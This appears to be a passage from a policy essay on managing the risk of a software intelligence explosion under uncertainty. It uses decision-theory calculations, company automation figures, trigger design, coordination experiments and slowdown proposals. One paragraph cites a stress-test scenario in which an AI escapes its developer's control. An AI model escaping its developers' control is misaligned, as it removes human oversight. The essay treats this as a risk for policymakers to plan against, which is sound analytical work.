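In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's website in December, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue against relying on probabilities. The views are their own, not the OECD's. They say the usual way of assessing risk, multiplying likelihood by severity, needs estimates that nobody can make with confidence for many AI risks. They cite gaps in the evidence documented by the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Bengio. For example, experts may know that AI can help with some cyberattacks without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. Waiting for conclusive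 data could mean acting too late, so they recommend making society more resilient in the meantime.

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) summarises 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 to find out how people would cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Players from government, business and civil society faced imaginary crises caused by AGI. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has.

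The players' agreement is some evidence that governments lack plans for severe disruption, but not that such disruption is likely, because the games assumed it from the start. A separate RAND strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because much about the path to superintelligence is unknown.

### Three versions of one tipping point

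On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that this meant the point at which AI improves itself "without human direction". Lynch and Corbett (2026), in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, instead described it as the point at which AI causes more harm than good unless there are new guardrails. ABC News (2026) changed "approaching" to "at" in its headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

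These all differ from the threshold at r = 1. AI could do all its own research with r below 1, and it could do more harm than good without improving itself at all. Lynch and Corbett's version is closest to what a government would want to know because it concerns consequences, but it is the hardest to measure.

On the same day, Burnham's office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government's AI testing body. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. This problem exists on both sides of the threshold because companies are building more powerful systems anyway, though a high r would leave less time to solve it.

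Burnham wants a G20 agreement in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the agreement's core principle should be that humans must always keep control over AI systems.

The documents differ much more in how they describe the future than in whether governments should start preparing.

| Source | Form | What the outcome depends on | Likelihood | Requested action |
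|---|---|---|---|---|
| September paper | conditional statement | r, and several possible bottlenecks | ranges for r only | require data from companies, develop ways to constrain an explosion, prepare to adapt |
| UK scenarios | five scenarios | six uncertainties, including AI's rate of improvement | outside its scope | test policies against different futures |
| OECD article | advice | risks that are hard to predict | often too uncertain to use | reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm, stay able to adapt |
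| RAND games | role-playing | AGI, which the games assume | AGI "remains hypothetical" | prepare before a crisis |
| Burnham | warning | AI improving itself without human direction | "soon", with no figure | agree that humans must keep control |

Governments could start on everything in the last column without knowing r. Deciding when to go beyond preparation is harder. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They offer what the Thames plan calls signposts, but they don't propose triggers, the readings at which governments would activate the measures.

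### A briefing for a minister

A briefing could explain the threshold in one paragraph without claiming that r is above or below it. The example below gives a numerical range because the experiments on public trust suggest that ranges damage trust less than vague hedges do. It leaves out the 49 per cent figure because a busy minister would almost certainly mistake it for a probability.

> If AI takes over AI research, progress could keep accelerating even without more chips. In the standard model, this happens only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Central estimates of this return range from about 0.8 to 1.9 doublings, and most of their error ranges include 1, so we can't tell you whether it is above 1 or give you a reliable probability. Even if it is, a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent lasting acceleration. If the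 return is below 1, progress could still be several times faster than today for a while, because automation would add so many researchers. We would change our assessment if company data showed that the cost of running AI was falling much faster, or much more slowly, than research effort was growing. Trials of how much researchers achieve with fewer chips could also change it. You don't need to wait for this evidence to decide whether companies should report such data, whether to write emergency plans or whether to strengthen defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The evidence matters much more for deciding whether to cap efficiency improvements, because a cap wouldn't be needed to prevent runaway acceleration if the return were below 1.

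## Choosing AI policy before the threshold is known

A minister who has read such a briefing still has to decide which precautions to pay for before anyone knows r. The choice depends on what each precaution costs, how much harm it would prevent, and whether it would help even if no explosion happens. A simple calculation shows when a better estimate of r would be useful.

### What perfect information is worth

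Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if a software intelligence explosion occurs, but achieves nothing otherwise. If the probability of an explosion is P, a government that does nothing can expect to lose P × L. The precaution is therefore worth buying when

P > C/L

A government that knew the future would pay C only if an explosion was coming, which costs P × C on average. A government that doesn't know has to pick the cheaper of C and P × L. The value of perfect information is the difference:

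Value of information = min(C, P × L) − P × C

The table sets P at 0.49, the share of Tadepalli's draws that explode. This is a convenient number near a half and is not meant as an estimate of the probability.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth buying if P exceeds | Best choice at 0.49 | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/20 | 5% | buy | 0.026 L |
| L/4 | 25% | buy | 0.13 L |
| L/2 | 50% | don't buy, narrowly | 0.245 L |
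| 9L/10 | 90% | don't buy | 0.05 L |

Knowing the answer is worth almost a quarter of the loss if the precaution costs half as much as the loss, but less than 3 per cent if it costs a twentieth as much. Two forecasters who put the probability of the loss at 10 and 90 per cent should both buy the cheaper precaution. Information is also worth little when a precaution costs nearly as much as the loss, because few forecasts would justify buying the precaution.

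### Regret, and precautions that only partly work

A government that distrusts all probabilities could choose by minimax regret instead. The regrets for the same decision are:

| | Explosion | No explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0 | C |
| Don't buy | L − C | 0 |

Buying the precaution has the smaller maximum regret whenever its cost, C, is less than half of the loss, L. Someone who put the probability of an explosion at exactly 50 per cent would make the same choice, so the rule doesn't really avoid probabilities. Under the rule, the government would buy a precaution that costs a quarter of the loss even if every forecaster put the probability at 10 per cent.

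The calculation so far assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, it is worth buying when P × e × L exceeds C, where P is the probability of an explosion, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the precaution. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss and prevents a fifth of it is worth buying if P is above 25 per cent. If it prevents only a tenth, P has to be above 50 per cent, and if it prevents less than a twentieth, it is never worth buying. The effectiveness of a precaution can therefore matter as much as the probability of an explosion, and engineers can often test how well a precaution works.

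Many precautions do some good even without an explosion. If L is 100, a precaution that costs 5 and prevents 20 in losses from an explosion has a critical probability of 25 per cent. If it is also worth 4 without an explosion, the critical probability falls to about 6 per cent. If it is worth 5 or more without an explosion, the government should buy it whatever the probability, and information about r has no value for this decision.

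Suppose the government could learn the truth by waiting for better evidence, but the precaution would then work less well. When the precaution's cost, C, is half the loss, L, waiting is worthwhile as long as the precaution keeps more than half its effect. When C is a twentieth of L, waiting is a mistake if the delay reduces the precaution's effect by more than about 5 per cent. The government therefore has the least reason to delay cheap precautions.

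### Sorting the proposals

The table sorts the main proposals by how far the choice depends on the regime.

| Proposal | Value without an explosion | Does the choice depend on the regime? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing institutions | high, since rapid progress of any kind raises many of the same problems | little |
| Resilience | high, through fewer and cheaper accidents | little |
| Company reporting | moderate | little |
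| Triggers agreed in advance | low, but they cost little until they fire | only through the action they start |
| Pacing the frontier | extra time for safety work, at the price of delayed benefits | partly |
| Capping efficiency | little | almost entirely |
| The AI 2040 plan | depends on how dangerous superintelligence is | partly |

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the broadest case for preparing institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that societies would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. They point out that some of these problems would arrive before the well-aligned superintelligent AI that some people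 expect to solve them, and that some opportunities to act would close early.

The problem with such a list is its length. Defences against engineered diseases are valuable however fast progress is, whereas rules for dividing up the solar system will matter soon only if progress is extremely fast. A small team of space lawyers is still easy to justify, because it costs a tiny fraction of what is at stake. But ministers' attention is scarcer than money, and a government that tries to prepare for every possibility may do the work badly.

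Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar recommendation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but from the opposite forecast. They expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They also warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by concentrating power. People with opposite forecasts both favour preparation, which is a good sign that the case for it doesn't depend on r.

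Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a competitive reason. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life because companies are putting unpredictable systems into already complicated infrastructure. A country that gets advanced AI first could lose its lead to one that adopts it later but suffers less damage. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 60 to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains the same and loses 30. The second country's total net gain overtakes the first's less than three years after the second starts.

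Resilience works best against damage that people can survive and repair. Jackson deliberately concentrates on futures between abundance and extinction, and the argument for resilience is much weaker for extinction-level outcomes, where there may be nobody left to recover. Building resilience is sensible in both regimes, but it may not be enough in an explosion.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

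In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI able to take over the world if misaligned and to double the rate of technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He objects to ministers who respond to such uncertainty by picking whichever plausible date suits them, and compares them to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

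Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared. But he also defends projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project has roughly a four-in-five chance of finishing in time. If unfinished work is worthless, the project has to be only 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one to be the better choice. For someone who puts the chance of finishing in time at one in five, it has to be five times as valuable.

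People can use a broad distribution over AI timelines as an excuse to ignore new evidence. Ord wrote before METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier afterwards. Someone with a broad distribution should also move their dates earlier, though by less than someone whose whole forecast depended on the old trend.

### Whether the explosion question matters

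In November 2026 Noah Smith doubted that the safety debate should be about an intelligence explosion. There is a good case for this view, because the measures in the first three rows of the table are worth having in either regime, and automation alone could outpace a slow government even with r below 1. On this view, years of argument about r have distracted people from work they could already have agreed on.

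But the argument doesn't extend to expensive measures. Perfect information is worth ten times as much for a precaution that costs half the loss it is meant to prevent as for one that costs a twentieth. An international halt to AI development could easily cost half the loss, and a high r would also leave less time to negotiate it. Smith's doubt therefore supports taking inexpensive precautions without waiting for an estimate of r, but it doesn't justify giving up on measuring r.

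### What the companies' figures measure

Governments can't observe r directly, so any trigger has to use something companies can measure. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the most detailed figures so far on how much of their research AI performs.

| Figure | Period | Published | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | August | mid-September | Anthropic, using ratings from its own models |
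| OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for every human workday | mid-August | 6 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks alone | October | 18 November | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before | year to October | 5 November | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The first three were about three to five weeks old when they came out, only slightly older than the infections reflected in Britain's weekly R. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Anthropic published its figure together with three proposed measurements. Claude's share had been under 1 per cent in February, so a government receiving such figures once a year could have missed almost the whole rise.

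These figures help track automation but don't measure r. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), comes closer to providing the data needed to estimate r because it covers both inputs, such as the use of agents and researchers' time, and outputs, including an index of capabilities. To calculate r, a regulator would also need to know how fast total research effort and software efficiency grew over the same period.

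An average success rate can hide poor performance on the tasks that hold research back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives coding agents' success rates as 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. That code affects the cost of running AI, which is the more likely bottleneck in Tadepalli's model, so the agents may be weakest at the tasks that matter most for research progress.

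Task length also affects when a trigger would fire. For two- to four-hour tasks, success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If both trends stayed linear, the shorter tasks would reach 50 per cent in a little over a month and the longer ones in about five. Two regulators who both wrote "half of research tasks" into law could therefore act almost four months apart if they measured tasks of different lengths.

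OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) acknowledges the limits of such data. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also warned that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret.

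Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain, while METR found that overall progress had only doubled.

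These numbers may all be compatible. Cotra reasons that better software is only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally for finding improvements, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, because the required gain is the square of the speed-up. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so the gain needed by now might be about tenfold. A trigger set at "five times" could therefore have been reached already or be far from being reached, depending on which quantity it referred to.

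Staff surveys would be a poor choice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

### A trigger at twice the old pace

Anthropic already has a trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the trigger is met only if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than to more chips or other inputs.

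In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. The private central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. A policy with a single cut-off at 2 would treat 1.97 and 2 differently, although no sensible precaution depends on so small a difference.

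In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July, which is long enough for AI's time horizon to double at its recent pace. In the same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had.

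More careful measurement wouldn't have settled the matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 had a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. Governments that replace r with a trigger therefore get a new threshold, and the error ranges again fall on both sides of it.

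Policymakers can choose where to set the trigger. If the true pace is exactly twice the old one, an unbiased estimate will fall below two about half the time, and a trigger set at two will fail to fire. With errors the size of METR's, the trigger has to be set at about 1.5 to have a 95 per cent chance of firing by the time the pace has doubled. A lower trigger would produce more false alarms, which is acceptable if the action imposes little burden. For instance, a low trigger could start more frequent reporting, and a higher one could start restrictions on training.

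Anthropic's control over the process is harder to fix than noise. The company wrote the threshold, supplied the data and decided what the public could see. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

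This is a serious argument against full publication, because publication could strengthen the feedback loop that the measurements are meant to track, but it isn't an argument against showing the evidence to a government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. OpenAI itself wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. The requirement would be a small burden compared with what is at stake, and without it a company can stop publishing a figure just as the figure becomes alarming.

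Even good signposts may not give much warning. CSET warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and the recent acceleration surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Triggers are therefore most useful for actions that take weeks, since actions that take years have to start before the trigger is met.

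### Cooperation when nobody knows where the threshold is

A trigger that binds one company does little if its competitors carry on. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in climate change experiments published in 2012 and 2014. Each player could contribute money to a common effort, and everyone suffered a large loss if their total contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups usually cooperated when they knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold.

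An invented example shows how uncertainty about a threshold can discourage countries from contributing. Ten countries each lose 20 if their contributions total less than 100. If the other nine have given 90, the last country gains by giving 10 to avoid losing 20. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Giving 10 then reduces the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 to that country. Each country therefore keeps its money, although the ten together would gain 20 from each contribution of 10.

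Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 30, the average is still 20, and the last country still contributes. Narrowing the range for the threshold helps only if the range becomes narrow enough. In the example, a country gains from contributing only if the range is less than 20 wide, so cutting it from 100 to 50 changes nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in their 2014 experiment.

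AI may be an easier case because fewer parties are involved. If the same total loss of 200 fell on two countries instead of ten, each would lose 100, and cooperation could survive a range up to 100 wide. The United States and China have more reason to restrain themselves than ten equal powers would. But restraint in the experiments cost only money, while a company that slows down may also give a rival the lead.

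*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies these findings to AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha says the companies have clear internal triggers but argues that their policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. He or she proposes using robust decision making to stress-test the policies against hundreds of futures. In one such future, an AI escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response for this case in the current policies.

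The practical proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Companies could post bonds, which they would forfeit if the conditions for acting were met and they did nothing. Each party would then know roughly how the others intended to respond, without having to agree on how likely an explosion is.

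Mengesha expects resistance, because written triggers reduce a company's freedom and bargaining power, and false alarms create pressure to weaken the rules. Companies could also file plans vague enough to fit any response. Still, the experiments give a strong reason to agree on a published reading as the trigger instead of promising to stay below r = 1. The parties choose the trigger, so they know where it is even when they don't know where the threshold is. Noisier measurements reduce this advantage.

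### Slowing down

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for action beyond measurement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination to limit how fast the most capable systems advance. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" development.

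Slower progress gives people more time to test safeguards whether r is above or below the threshold, but how much slowing they need depends partly on r. Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, stretching the first ten doublings after full automation to a year would require slowing progress 2.5-fold if r is 0.8 and almost fourfold if r is 1.2, so a mild slowdown would not be enough in either case.

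Restricting particular models may not slow research much. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra models to more secure environments because of signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, Astra's computing power fell by 59.2 per cent, while that of other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the reduction, which implies that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction may still have served its security purpose, but a government that wants to slow progress would have to limit total research compute or control how companies use the compute freed by restricting a model.

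The main objection to pacing is that it delays medical and economic benefits and could let countries that don't take part catch up. A cap on efficiency has the same drawbacks, and unlike general pacing, it has little purpose if r is below 1. Pacing is easier to defend as a temporary measure with a stated aim, such as showing that people can monitor the next generation of models, than as a permanent policy that assumes one regime.

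### The AI 2040 plan

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, contains the most ambitious proposal. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine. Larsen and colleagues recommend this plan but do not present it as their best guess about what will happen.

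Larsen and colleagues expect companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and they believe the race to build it would probably end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Even a company that kept control of its AI might leave a handful of people in charge of the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Both dangers could arise even if r is not above 1, although slower progress toward such AI would leave more time for less burdensome remedies. Larsen and colleagues deserve credit for describing how their plan would work year by year, which makes its weak points easier to find.

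One weak point of Plan A is its openness. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence because the evidence might help other developers, whereas Plan A is meant to help them so that nobody has a dangerous lead. If the agreement collapsed, more companies could then build dangerous systems. The plan also needs two rival governments to verify each other's research, and it delays the benefits of superintelligence for years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, most of that delay would be unnecessary.

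For a measure this expensive, learning whether an explosion is likely would be very valuable, but only if the measure was still available afterwards. Suppose the agreement would cost 50 and prevent a loss of 100, and governments will learn the truth by 2029. If the probability of an explosion is 0.49, being able to choose then is worth 24.5. If inspectors couldn't check what data centres were doing, no agreement would be possible and the knowledge would be worth nothing. Spending 1 now on verification methods would therefore be an excellent investment, even for a government that currently thinks the agreement isn't worth its cost.
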